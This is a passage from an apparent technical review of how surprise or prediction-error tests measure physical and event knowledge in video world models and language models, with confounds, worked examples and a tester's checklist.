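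On average, error was higher for the frozen versions than for the original video. In about 84% of windows, the original had no more error than the average of its frozen versions. In an earlier pilot with ten other videos, six contained a high-scoring stretch in which almost nothing moved.

This is a reason not to treat every peak in the error as an event, but it doesn't mean that 84% of V-JEPA 2's surprise is spurious. Physion++ contains no impossible events, so the figure can't be a rate of false alarms (ordinary events that a surprise threshold flags as impossible). A frozen video is also strange in itself, particularly if it leaves an object hanging in mid-air. Freezing changes both what the model has seen before and what it has to predict, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of motion. The encoder also processed all 16 frames before the researchers selected the context, so the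 frames to be predicted could influence the prediction.

Colour raises a different problem, because a sudden change of colour may itself be impossible. Objects don't normally turn from red to blue, and GRASP tests for this. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026), which tests world models on outdoor robot video, also counts colour swaps and sudden jumps in brightness as violations, alongside teleportation and time reversal. A model that reacts to a sudden colour change may have correctly learned that objects keep their colour.

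A tester can avoid this by changing the colours of the whole video, so that nothing changes colour partway through. Hristov and colleagues did this with one window from each Physion++ video. Shifting the hue throughout lowered V-JEPA 2's error by 0.0031, and darkening the video by a fifth lowered it by 0.0027. Changing only the last four frames had no clear effect. Both reductions are small, about a tenth of the difference between moving and frozen videos. But the averages that decide surprise tests are also small, so it is a concern that a video in the wrong colours can be less surprising than the original.

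Appearance can interfere partly because it often changes the representation more than the impossible event does. For 57 scenes from IntPhys 2, Hristov and colleagues measured how far different changes move V-JEPA 2's final representation of a video. Rotating all the hues by a quarter of the colour wheel moved it about four times as far as replacing the possible event with the impossible one. However, adding such distances barely improved predictions of the difference in error between impossible and possible events in the falling-sphere experiment. The setting, the colour treatment and simple visual statistics already explained about 77% of the variation in that difference.

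In an earlier pilot, the researchers compared a colour change directly with a physical violation. After the first second, one object either changed colour or jumped upwards by a fraction of its own size and stayed there. The two changes raised the error by similar amounts, but with only eight scenes they could have missed a large difference.

### LeWorldModel and colour

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, report a much more encouraging result. LeWorldModel is a small world model built for planning. It predicts the representation of the next frame from the frames so far and an action. They tested it in three simulated environments:

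- TwoRoom, where a red dot moves between two rooms through a door;
- PushT, where a blue dot pushes a T-shaped block into position;
- OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube.

In each environment, the researchers compared an ordinary trajectory with two altered ones, one in which an object suddenly changed colour and one in which one or more objects teleported to random positions. Teleporting raised LeWorldModel's surprise significantly in all three environments (p < 0.01), while changing colour raised it less, and not significantly. The researchers concluded that LeWorldModel is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. Two other world models, PLDM and DINO-WM, reacted to both kinds of change in TwoRoom and PushT.

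Hristov and colleagues tested the released LeWorldModel on TwoRoom and PushT, using 256 episodes for each, and found that colour affects its prediction error. They first held the outcome fixed and gave the model the wrong action. Its error rose, which shows that its predictions depend on the action. They then changed the colours in a scene where nothing moved. In PushT, when they matched the two changes to alter the pixels by about the same amount, the colour change raised the error more than the wrong action did.

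The two results can both be right, because the papers compare colour changes with different things. Teleporting puts an object far from where it should be, whereas a wrong action in these tests leaves it only a short distance from where the model predicted. LeWorldModel could easily react most to teleporting, less to a colour change, and least to a small error in position. Matching the size of the changes in pixels doesn't establish how large a physical change must be for a fair comparison, because two changes of the same size in pixels can be very different in the model's representation.

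The size of the change also differs within the first paper. In PushT, Maes and colleagues teleported both the dot and the block but recoloured only the block, so part of the difference in surprise may come from changing two objects instead of one.

Baselines matter as well, because scenes differ in difficulty. Hristov and colleagues give average errors for DINO-WM in PushT that show how misleading this can be:

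| Test | Error before | Error after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves, and the colours change | 0.062 | 0.112 | 0.050 |
| The scene moves, and the model gets the wrong action | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.003 |

DINO-WM's error increases about 16 times as much for the colour change as for the wrong action. The wrong action has the higher final error, but almost all of that error was there before the action was wrong. A tester who compared only the final errors would wrongly conclude that DINO-WM is more sensitive to actions than to colour.

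Maes and colleagues do compare each altered trajectory with an unaltered one, so this mistake doesn't explain their result. Their argument is weaker where they infer that teleporting and recolouring differ in effect because only teleporting had a significant one. Recolouring may have had a real effect that their test was too small to detect, and they don't report a direct test of one against the other.

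*Two Actions from One State* (2026) later compared the two changes more directly, testing LeWorldModel on 100 matched events in each environment. The surprise at teleporting was 1.3 times the surprise at recolouring in TwoRoom, 2.5 times in PushT and 1.9 times in OGBench-Cube. This supports Maes and colleagues' finding that teleporting causes more surprise, though in TwoRoom it causes only slightly more. For Fork-JEPA, the paper's new model, the ratios are 7.5, 3.4 and 3.0, so a model can separate the two changes more sharply than LeWorldModel does.

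Ratios depend on whether the baseline is subtracted first. If an ordinary frame scores 1, a recoloured one 2 and a teleported one 3, the ratio of teleported to recoloured is 1.5 before subtracting the baseline and 2 after. The two PushT tests also aren't quite comparable because the new experiment recoloured the goal region instead of the block.

The choice of colour can also change the result. In a further PushT experiment, Hristov and colleagues recoloured the block either blue, like the dot that pushes it, or orange, which appears nowhere else in the scene. The two versions changed the same number of pixels by almost exactly the same amount. When the block changed colour only in the frame to be predicted, blue gave a higher error than orange in 233 of 256 episodes. The average gap was 0.49, larger than the 0.38 increase in error from completely reversing the model's actions. When the block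 had the same colour throughout, the gap fell to 0.11.

The model may have learned that the blue object is the one that pushes. If so, it would have reason to expect different movements when a block is blue, and reacting to the colour would be sensible. Hristov and colleagues leave this open. Testing one colour is therefore not enough to conclude that the model does not react to colour changes in general.

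### One threshold for every scene

Every comparison so far has been between a video and an altered version of it. To judge a single event, a user of the model has to pick a threshold and treat any error above it as a sign of something impossible. The threshold has to work in scenes that weren't used to choose it.

Hristov and colleagues chose a threshold on 24 versions of the falling-sphere scene, then applied it unchanged to the 256 new ones. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of possible events not flagged and the share of impossible events flagged. Guessing gives 50%.

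| Setting | False alarms | Missed violations | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 46% | 27.1% |
| Gap in the platform | 38% | 1% | 80.7% |
| Average of both | 69% | 23% | 53.9% |

The overall figure of 53.9% (95% interval 52.1% to 55.8%) is reliably better than guessing, but only slightly, and has little practical value. Every time the sphere landed normally on the solid platform, its error was above the threshold. A program that never flagged anything would have had a balanced accuracy of 50% there, much better than the actual 27.1%.

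Choosing the threshold more carefully wouldn't solve this. When a random impossible video is compared with a random possible one, the impossible video has the higher error 88% of the time in scenes with a gap, but only 8% of the time in scenes with a solid platform. Because the order is nearly always wrong in scenes with a platform, changing the threshold can raise accuracy there to about 50% at best. A higher threshold might reduce false alarms in scenes with a gap, where the order is mostly right, but the user would have to know which kind of scene each video showed.

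Changing the colours made the overall result slightly worse. Balanced accuracy was 52.4% when the hue was different throughout and 51.5% when it changed suddenly. The 51.5% is again an average of two very different results, since accuracy rose to 85.7% over the gap and fell to 17.2% on the solid platform.

Hristov and colleagues note that they tested thresholds on only one model and one family of simulated scenes, without trying real video or other materials, and that a model trained on more varied videos might be less sensitive to appearance. They don't set an acceptable rate of false alarms, which would depend on the use, or claim to have found a general limit on how well such models can detect anomalies or plan. Still, a threshold that fails when a gap in a platform closes would need much more testing before anyone relied on it.

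### A checklist for testers

Hristov and colleagues regard two checks as decisive for using prediction error as physical surprise: whether impossible events have the higher error within each relevant condition, and how often a fixed threshold gives false alarms or misses violations when the conditions change. Together with the other experiments, this suggests the following order of work:

1. Mark where and when the violation becomes visible. Compute accuracy there as well as over the whole video, and look at the pairs where the two disagree.
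2. Mirror the videos, and reverse those in which gravity or momentum matters. Surprise at a mirrored video is a warning sign.
3. Show each path in a setting where it is possible and one where it is impossible. Report the accuracy for each setting separately.
4. Freeze some ordinary videos and change the colours of others from the first frame to the last, using more than one colour. Compare increases over each video's own baseline, not final scores.
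5. If the model takes actions as input, give it the wrong action for the same outcome. The error should rise.
6. Choose a threshold on one set of scenes, apply it unchanged to new ones, and report false alarms and missed violations for each kind of scene.

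## Measuring surprise in language models

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a tester can compute surprisal directly instead of measuring a distance. Otherwise the test works as it does for video, with two matched sentences in place of the two videos.

The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words, each given the words before it:

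$$s(w_1 \dots w_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

If two sentences differ only in their last word, the terms for all the earlier words cancel, and the difference is

$$S = \log P(\text{possible word} \mid \text{context}) - \log P(\text{impossible word} \mid \text{context})$$

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, use sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" and change the last word. Here are five of their endings with invented probabilities:

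| Ending | Could it happen? | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes, and it is typical | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| patient | yes, but it is unusual | 0.0005 | 7.6 |
| medication | no | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| guest | yes, but it is unusual | 0.00002 | 10.8 |
| stamp | no | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

With "doctor" and "stamp", S is 13.8 − 3.9 = 9.9, and the model gets the pair right. With "guest" and "medication", S is 9.2 − 10.8 = −1.6, and the model gets it wrong, although a guest could discover a cure and a medication couldn't.

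The main difficulty with the test is that surprisal combines several causes of low probability in one number. A word can have a low probability because the event it describes can't happen, because the event rarely happens, because the word has little to do with the rest of the sentence, or because the word is rare.

### Early results

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), on 1,215 pairs of sentences. Many pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so a model can't identify the plausible sentence in these pairs from word frequency alone.

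The models almost always gave the possible event a higher probability than the impossible one. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", though they still did better than chance. Their scores depended partly on wording. The scores were similar for active and passive versions of a sentence but changed more when synonyms replaced the words.

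Michaelov and colleagues object that the possible event in such comparisons is always typical, so a model that had learned only which events are common would also pass. To find out whether a model distinguishes impossible events from unusual ones, the tester needs to include possible events that rarely happen.

An older example describes a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills a sweater with something instead. Clothes are the usual choice, leaves are odd but would work, and water wouldn't work at all. In a 2022 experiment with sentences like these, GPT-3 on average gave the odd but workable choice a higher probability than the unworkable one, but BERT and RoBERTa did not do so consistently.

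### Possibility, typicality and relatedness

Michaelov and colleagues separated three properties of a sentence's last word: whether it makes the event possible, whether it makes the event typical, and whether it is related in meaning to the rest of the sentence. In a sentence about curing a disease, "patient" and "guest" make the event possible and "medication" and "stamp" make it impossible, but only "patient" and "medication" are related to curing a disease.

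The impossible sentences are all animacy violations, in which an object does something that only a person or an animal can do. The English test has 154 pairs for each comparison. The researchers added a full stop to every sentence, since "by the brake" could otherwise be the start of "by the brake inspector". They tested 40 base models (models trained only to predict text), including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of any model:

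| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| typical and related (doctor) | unrelated (stamp) | 95–100% |
| typical and related (doctor) | related (medication) | 86–98% |
| unusual but related (patient) | unrelated (stamp) | 87–99% |
| unusual but related (patient) | related (medication) | 69–79% |
| unusual and unrelated (guest) | unrelated (stamp) | 68–85% |
| unusual and unrelated (guest) | related (medication) | 17–43% |

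In the last row, every model did worse than chance. The models tended to assign a higher probability to a brake giving a car a parking ticket than to an explorer giving it one.

It helps to treat surprisal as a sum again. Let v be the extra surprisal when the event is impossible, and u the extra surprisal when the last word is unrelated. For the four comparisons with an unusual possible event, the difference is

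- v + u for "patient" and "stamp";
- v for "patient" and "medication", and for "guest" and "stamp";
- v − u for "guest" and "medication".

Accuracy is above 50% when only v matters and below 50% when u counts against v. The models therefore seem to react to something like possibility, but more strongly to relatedness. Even v may partly reflect typicality, because it is unusual for a patient to discover a cure but unheard of for a medication to do so.

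The models did worse in Mandarin, where the test has 57 pairs for each comparison. On the hardest comparison, the 25 models that had learned Mandarin scored between 22% and 50%. When both endings were unrelated to the sentence, the models averaged only about 55%, so those sentences show little sign of v.

Models also did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. But after the researchers accounted for word frequency, relatedness and typicality still predicted which English pairs the models got right.

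Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of the Pythia model at 20 points during training to see whether larger models rely less on relatedness. On the easier comparisons, accuracy rose with training, and the larger models tended to finish highest. On the hardest comparison, accuracy never rose clearly above chance. After full training, the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, scored 30% on it, and the largest, with 12 billion, scored 29%.

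All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show how the best current models would do. Relatedness affects people's predictions too. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment with a story about a visit to an art museum, in which someone waits in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". Neither of the last two makes sense, but readers still expected "painting" more than "toothbrush". Relatedness usually helps models predict the next word, but it makes surprisal a poor measure of possibility when the two conflict.

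### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable

Chilling a drink using fire is impossible, but it might happen in a fairy tale, whereas it is hard to imagine any world in which someone chills a drink using yesterday. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, call this second kind of event inconceivable. They wrote 70 phrases with an ending for each of four categories, and tested both people and models on them.

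In one experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into the categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable. In another, 50 people rated each event's likelihood from 0 to 100.

| Category | Example ending for "chilling a drink using" | People's choices that matched the category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
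| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

The percentages and ratings cover all the phrases in a category, not just the example. People could usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, yet they rated both as almost equally unlikely, with no statistically detectable difference. They must therefore use something other than a simple judgement of likelihood to tell them apart. One suggestion is that an inconceivable phrase is like an attempt to take the square root of the word "dog", which a computer program would reject before calculating anything.

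The researchers then measured surprisal in three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable events. It distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones, which people's likelihood ratings did not.

A simpler program that estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not distinguish the four categories. Word frequency doesn't explain the models' results either, because the inconceivable endings were on average more common phrases than those in the other three categories, which should have lowered their surprisal.

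However, although the averages differ, a tester often couldn't tell which category an event belonged to from its surprisal alone. Surprisal varied widely within both the impossible and the inconceivable categories, whereas people rated nearly all of these events close to zero.

These results probably look better than those of Michaelov and colleagues partly because the improbable endings suit their contexts. Snow, for example, is related to chilling a drink because it is cold. The test doesn't deliberately pair an unrelated possible ending with a related impossible one. Its impossible events are also mostly violations of physics, whereas Michaelov and colleagues use "impossible" for events that other researchers call inconceivable, such as a stamp discovering a cure.

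Longer endings usually have lower probabilities, so Hu, Sosa and Ullman average the surprisal over the tokens in an ending instead of adding it up. This can reverse a comparison. Suppose one ending is a single token with a probability of 0.01, and the other is two tokens with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9. The second ending is more surprising if the surprisals are added (7.0 versus 4.6), but less surprising if they are averaged (3.5 versus 4.6). A tester can avoid the choice by using endings with the same number of tokens.

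The text equivalent of a set of four would use each ending in two contexts, one where it is possible and one where it is impossible. For example, "fire" would be a normal ending for "heating a pot using". Hu, Sosa and Ullman say this is standard practice but wouldn't work for their inconceivable endings, because no everyday action with a physical object can be done "using yesterday". Instead, they checked the effect of word frequency statistically.

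### Ungrammatical sentences

Linguists have had a similar argument about grammar. When a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, some researchers take this as evidence that it has learned grammatical rules. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested whether ungrammatical sentences raise surprisal in a way that other odd sentences don't.

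They began with 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending in four ways:

- "cold beer", which is normal but less common;
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical;
- "cold tears", which is grammatical but strange;
- "cold laptops", which is grammatical but describes something nobody can drink.

In seven of the eight models, ungrammatical endings like "water cold" raised surprisal about as much as endings that were merely strange, and in the eighth the strange endings raised it more. Endings like "cold laptops" raised it most in all eight. If surprisal measured grammar, the ungrammatical endings should have stood out. The researchers compare surprisal to the face someone makes when tasting a bad dish. If too much salt is the only thing wrong with any of the dishes, the face will track the salt even though it isn't a test for salt.

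The high surprisal at "cold laptops" is encouraging for someone testing a model's knowledge of events. But high surprisal doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence, or whether anything is wrong with it.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, defend matched pairs against earlier versions of this criticism. They treat the probability of a sentence as depending on two things: how likely someone is to want to express its message, and whether the person makes a grammatical mistake. In simplified form, let P(m) be the probability of the message and e the small probability of one particular mistake. Then

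$$P(\text{grammatical}) \approx P(m) \qquad P(\text{ungrammatical}) \approx e\,P(m)$$

and the difference in surprisal is

$$S \approx \log P(m) - \log\big(e\,P(m)\big) = -\log e$$

The message cancels, so S depends only on how unusual the mistake is. If e is 0.001, S is about 6.9 whether the sentence is about going to a shop or riding a unicorn.

When sentences aren't matched, differences in their message can easily affect surprisal more than a grammatical error does. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a lower surprisal than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues therefore expect surprisal to separate unmatched sentences poorly. In their tests, GPT-2 and Llama 3 got about 80% of matched pairs right. But when the researchers pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical one scored better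 than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Video models have the same problem when videos are judged singly rather than in matched pairs.

In a revised version of their paper, Leivada and colleagues reply that a pair of sentences that differ only in grammar can't show that surprisal is specific to grammar, because the experimenter has removed every other possible cause. This seems right, but it is compatible with the defence, since a matched pair can show that a model reacts to a particular difference without showing what a high surprisal means in a new sentence.

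The defence is harder to apply to impossible events. A person can express the same message with or without a grammatical mistake, so the effect of the message can cancel out when the two sentences are compared. But "The guest discovered the cure" and "the medication discovered the cure" express different messages, because whether an event is possible is part of the message. Since the tester can't hold the message fixed, they have to match the sentences on typicality, relatedness and frequency instead, and can never be sure that nothing else differs.

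### Reading possibility from a model's representations

A model might represent an event as impossible and still give a sentence describing it a fairly high probability, because that probability also depends on whatever else makes the sentence's words likely. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched language models' internal representations for information about whether an event is possible.

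They used the phrases from *Shades of Zero*, turned into full sentences. For each pair, such as a probable and an impossible sentence, they recorded the model's representation at the final full stop and subtracted one from the other. They then averaged the differences over all N pairs:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{\text{probable}} - r_i^{\text{impossible}}\right)$$

The result is a direction in the space of representations. To classify a new pair of sentences, the researchers multiplied each sentence's representation by this direction, number by number, and added up the products. They classified the sentence with the higher total as the probable one. They computed a separate direction for each pair of categories and tested the directions on three other collections of sentences.

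In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probability on every comparison. They also worked on pairs similar to those that the models tested by Michaelov and colleagues got wrong, such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence ending in "traveler". Sentence probability was systematically wrong on these pairs. In smaller models the results were mixed, and sentence probability was better at distinguishing probable events from inconceivable ones.

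The researchers also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. These are their estimates for Gemma-2-9B, next to people's actual answers:

| "Someone is about to stay awake for" | People who said it was possible | Estimate from representations | Estimate from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

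Surprisal hardly changes even as the event goes from normal to impossible, so a tester who relied on it alone would conclude that the model knows almost nothing about how long people can stay awake.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the directions come from labelled examples of possible and impossible events, while sentence probability uses no labels. As with a trained probe, finding the information doesn't show that the model uses it. Lepori and colleagues have some early evidence that it does. When they added the directions to a model's representations as it wrote, its sentences became stranger in roughly the intended way. Gemma-2-2B normally suggested measuring furniture with a tape measure or a ruler, but it suggested a telescope or a microscope when the direction for impossible events was added. The method didn't always work, and a laser appeared among both the improbable and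 the impossible suggestions.

It is also unclear what the directions represent. The direction separating improbable from impossible events correlated with how likely people thought an event was, how easy it was to picture, whether the sentence made sense and how grammatical it was. The direction separating impossible from inconceivable events mostly followed how easy a sentence was to picture. A model could have such a direction without having learned why an event can't happen.

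*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) provides further evidence that this information exists before a model answers. In its test, a model classifies language as coherent or noncoherent. Information about the right category is weak or absent where the words enter the network and grows stronger in later layers. In layers 17 and 18, it predicts the model's own answer especially well. Sentence length and choice of words predict the category barely better than chance. The paper leaves open whether the model has a concept of impossibility. Showing that it does would require the result to hold for new systems of rules, other subjects and other models, and the information to play a causal part in the model's judgements.

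### Fiction and other contexts

Text describes many things that never happen, so the probability of a sentence differs from the probability of the event it describes. Hu, Sosa and Ullman illustrate this with "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing". The most likely next word is "dragon", and a model that gave it a low probability would predict text poorly. People may also write about unusual events disproportionately often, since ordinary events are seldom worth mentioning, and they use impossible descriptions as metaphors.

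A model's prediction can be thought of as an average over the kinds of text it might be reading:

$$P(\text{word}) = P(\text{ghost story})\,P(\text{word} \mid \text{ghost story}) + P(\text{realistic})\,P(\text{word} \mid \text{realistic})$$

Take the sentence "The visitor walked through the closed", and suppose that "door" has a probability of 0.3 in a ghost story and 0.0001 in realistic writing. The surprisal of "door" then depends on what the model has already read:

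| Probability that it is a ghost story | Probability of "door" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.297 | 1.2 |

The model's knowledge of doors is the same in every row, so a low surprisal may mean that a model expects solid objects to pass through each other, or just that it has recognised a ghost story. Given a single sentence without context, the model has to infer whether the text is fiction, as many of its training texts are.

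Testers can reduce the problem by describing everyday actions, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman do, or by beginning with a few sentences of ordinary news. A better test might use the same two endings after a realistic opening and after a fantastic one. A model that keeps track of each story's rules should assign a low probability to the ghost passing through the door after the realistic opening, but not after the fantastic one. If the probability is equally low after both, the model is probably reacting to the words.

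### How post-training changes probabilities

Most language models that people use have gone through post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Kauf and colleagues, Michaelov and colleagues, and Lepori and colleagues all focused on base models, which have not had this training. A base model's probabilities are estimates of what text comes next. After post-training, the probabilities also reflect which replies the trainers rewarded.

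A common method rewards good replies while penalising the model for moving too far from the base model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where r is the reward, β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. For two replies to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the difference in surprisal becomes

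$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{base}} + \frac{r(x,\text{possible}) - r(x,\text{impossible})}{\beta}$$

In the earlier example, S was −1.6 for "guest" and "medication". If the reward for the sensible sentence is higher by 0.2 and β is 0.1, S becomes −1.6 + 2 = 0.4, and the model gets the pair right. It may have learned only that people prefer sensible replies, and nothing new about guests or medications. Rewards for entertaining stories could lower S instead. Real training only approximates this formula, and a bare sentence isn't a reply to anything, so the effect on a test is hard to predict.

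In the experiment by Leivada and colleagues, "cold laptops" and similar endings raised surprisal the most, both in base models such as Gemma and in post-trained ones such as Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. But these models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. To isolate it, a tester would have to run the same pairs on a base model and its post-trained version, and report both scores.

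## Comparing surprise with tests scored on correct answers

To find out whether a model expects a hidden ball to reappear, a tester can measure the model's surprise when it doesn't. The tester can also ask the model whether the video is plausible, train a probe to read the answer from the model's representations, or stop the video while the ball is hidden and check whether the ball reappears in the model's continuation. The same model can pass some of these tests and fail others.

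| Test | What goes in | What counts as correct | What a pass shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | a matched pair of videos or sentences | the impossible one gets the higher surprise score | the model predicts the possible event better in these scenes | the score may depend on the path, the colours or the difficulty of the scene |
| Question | one video and a question in words | the answer matches the label | the model can report whether the event is possible | the model may prefer one answer, depend on the wording or use a shortcut |
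| Trained probe | the model's representations, with labels for some of the videos | the probe classifies or ranks new videos correctly | the representations contain information that separates the two kinds of video | the probe may have learned the task itself, and the model may never use the information |
| Generated outcome | the beginning of an event | the continuation matches what happened, or at least obeys physics | the model can produce the consequence | several outcomes may be reasonable, and a model may freeze the scene for other reasons |

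### Asking the model

Bordes and colleagues introduced IntPhys 2 in 2025 and also tested four multimodal language models on it. Each model watched one video at a time and had to say whether the objects behaved plausibly. The researchers told the model that the video came from a simulator and to ignore the quality of the simulation.

| Model | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% |
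| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 52.3% | 49.1% |

For the predictive models, each main-set figure is the model's best result from about a dozen runs with different settings. Guessing, scored the same way, would average about 52.6%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly better than that, and not by much.

The runs differed partly in the prompt. One prompt was an open question with an instruction to finish with yes or no. A longer one allowed only a yes or a no, and a variant of it allowed only a 1 or a 0. The prompt greatly affected the results, and none was best for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with words than with digits, while Qwen-VL 2.5 couldn't follow the instruction to answer with a digit. Models sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt and video, even at the setting that should remove randomness. Most models also did worse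 when given more frames.

### Models that prefer one answer

A model that calls every video possible gets half the answers right on a balanced test. Let h be the share of possible videos that a model calls possible, and f the share of impossible videos that it also calls possible. Its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h + (1-f)}{2}$$

Here are three invented models:

| Model | h | f | Accuracy |
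|---|---|---|---|
| always answers "possible" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| usually answers "possible" | 95% | 85% | 55% |
| has no preference | 55% | 45% | 55% |

The last two have the same accuracy, but the one that usually answers "possible" is better at telling the videos apart. To see this, suppose that each model rates plausibility on an internal scale, that the ratings follow a bell curve for each kind of video, and that the model answers "possible" above some threshold. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

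$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. This gives 1.645 − 1.036 ≈ 0.61 for the model that usually answers "possible" and 0.126 + 0.126 ≈ 0.25 for the model without a preference. With a better threshold, the first of these would get about 62% right. A tester should therefore report h and f separately. If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can also compare how probable "yes" is for the two videos in a pair, which removes the threshold altogether.

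This kind of bias is common. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer open models on IntPhys 2, and all scored between 48% and 50% when asked directly. One of them, LLaVA-OneVision-2, rated most events plausible whatever the video showed. The researchers then gave each model a written description of the video, a list of the events in it, and three similar cases with explanations from a library of labelled videos. The other three models rose to between 53% and 54%, but LLaVA-OneVision-2 rose only from 48% to 50%. All four were given only one frame per second, about ten per video, so they may have missed some of what happened.

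*From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the bias comes from. In one of its videos, dominoes fall although the ball rolling towards them never touches them. GPT-4o's explanation was that the ball had passed its kinetic energy to the dominoes. In another video, the ball misses and the dominoes stay up, which is possible, but GPT-4o described them as falling. A smaller model, VideoLLaMA3, made similar mistakes when asked about the whole video but correctly reported the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about a single frame. Training it on physics questions made its answers worse, because it used the correct concepts to describe a more elaborate collision that never happened.

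To measure this, Zhao and colleagues built matched pairs in which one video follows the expected course of events and the other doesn't. As in Minimal Video Pairs, a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing gives 25%. On 168 test pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 33% and GPT-4o 31%. Eight open models scored below chance, between 2% and 22%. Models did much better on expected events than on unexpected ones. After training on 660 other pairs with written explanations, two of the open models rose from about 13% to 42% and 46%.

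A model can fail a question because its expectation is too strong. If it expects dominoes to fall, it may report that they fell even when they stayed standing. In a surprise test, the same expectation would help it pass, since standing dominoes would be far from what it predicted. A wrong answer in words is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the expectation.

### Where question-based tests stand in late 2026

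The best multimodal language models now get more than 70% of IntPhys 2 right, up from 56% in 2025 but still far below people. Better vision is probably part of the reason for the improvement. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading systems on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra matched people on spatial reasoning in two dimensions (96.0 against 95.8) and came close in three dimensions (89.6 against 94.1). The systems did worse on video, where the best score was 75.6 for understanding, against 82.6 for people, and only 38.6 for locating when something happens. A model that struggles to tell when things happen may well miss a ball that vanishes for a moment.

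Reasoning before answering also helps. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) tested models on 400 still images of counter-intuitive actions. Leading proprietary models did very well, while open models that answered immediately scored at chance. Letting the open models reason first raised their scores, but it also produced a new kind of mistake, in which a model's reasoning led it to an answer that contradicted what was plainly visible.

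A model that scores well on simulated scenes may still miss errors elsewhere. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether multimodal language models could find physical errors in AI-generated videos. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the problem in about 74% of the faulty third-person videos and 90% of the first-person ones, although untrained viewers could easily see it. Newer models may do better, but anyone who wants to use one to check videos should first test it on the same kind of video.

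A correct yes or no reveals little about why the model gave it. In *PhysVista*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise IntPhys 2 for this, arguing that such questions mainly test shallow intuition. In their benchmark, models must mark the seconds in which the violation happens, name every principle it breaks, and choose a change that would make the event possible. A model that calls a video impossible because the lighting looks odd should fail these questions. But the questions are also harder for other reasons, so failing them doesn't prove that the model guessed its yes or no.

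### Probabilities and stated answers in text

A tester can compare a language model's predictions with its answers to questions about the same sentence. For example, the tester can measure the probabilities the model assigns to "doctor" and "stamp" as endings to "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", and can also ask the model which ending makes more sense.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared models' answers to prompts with the probabilities the models assigned to text. The answers were generally less accurate than the probabilities, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

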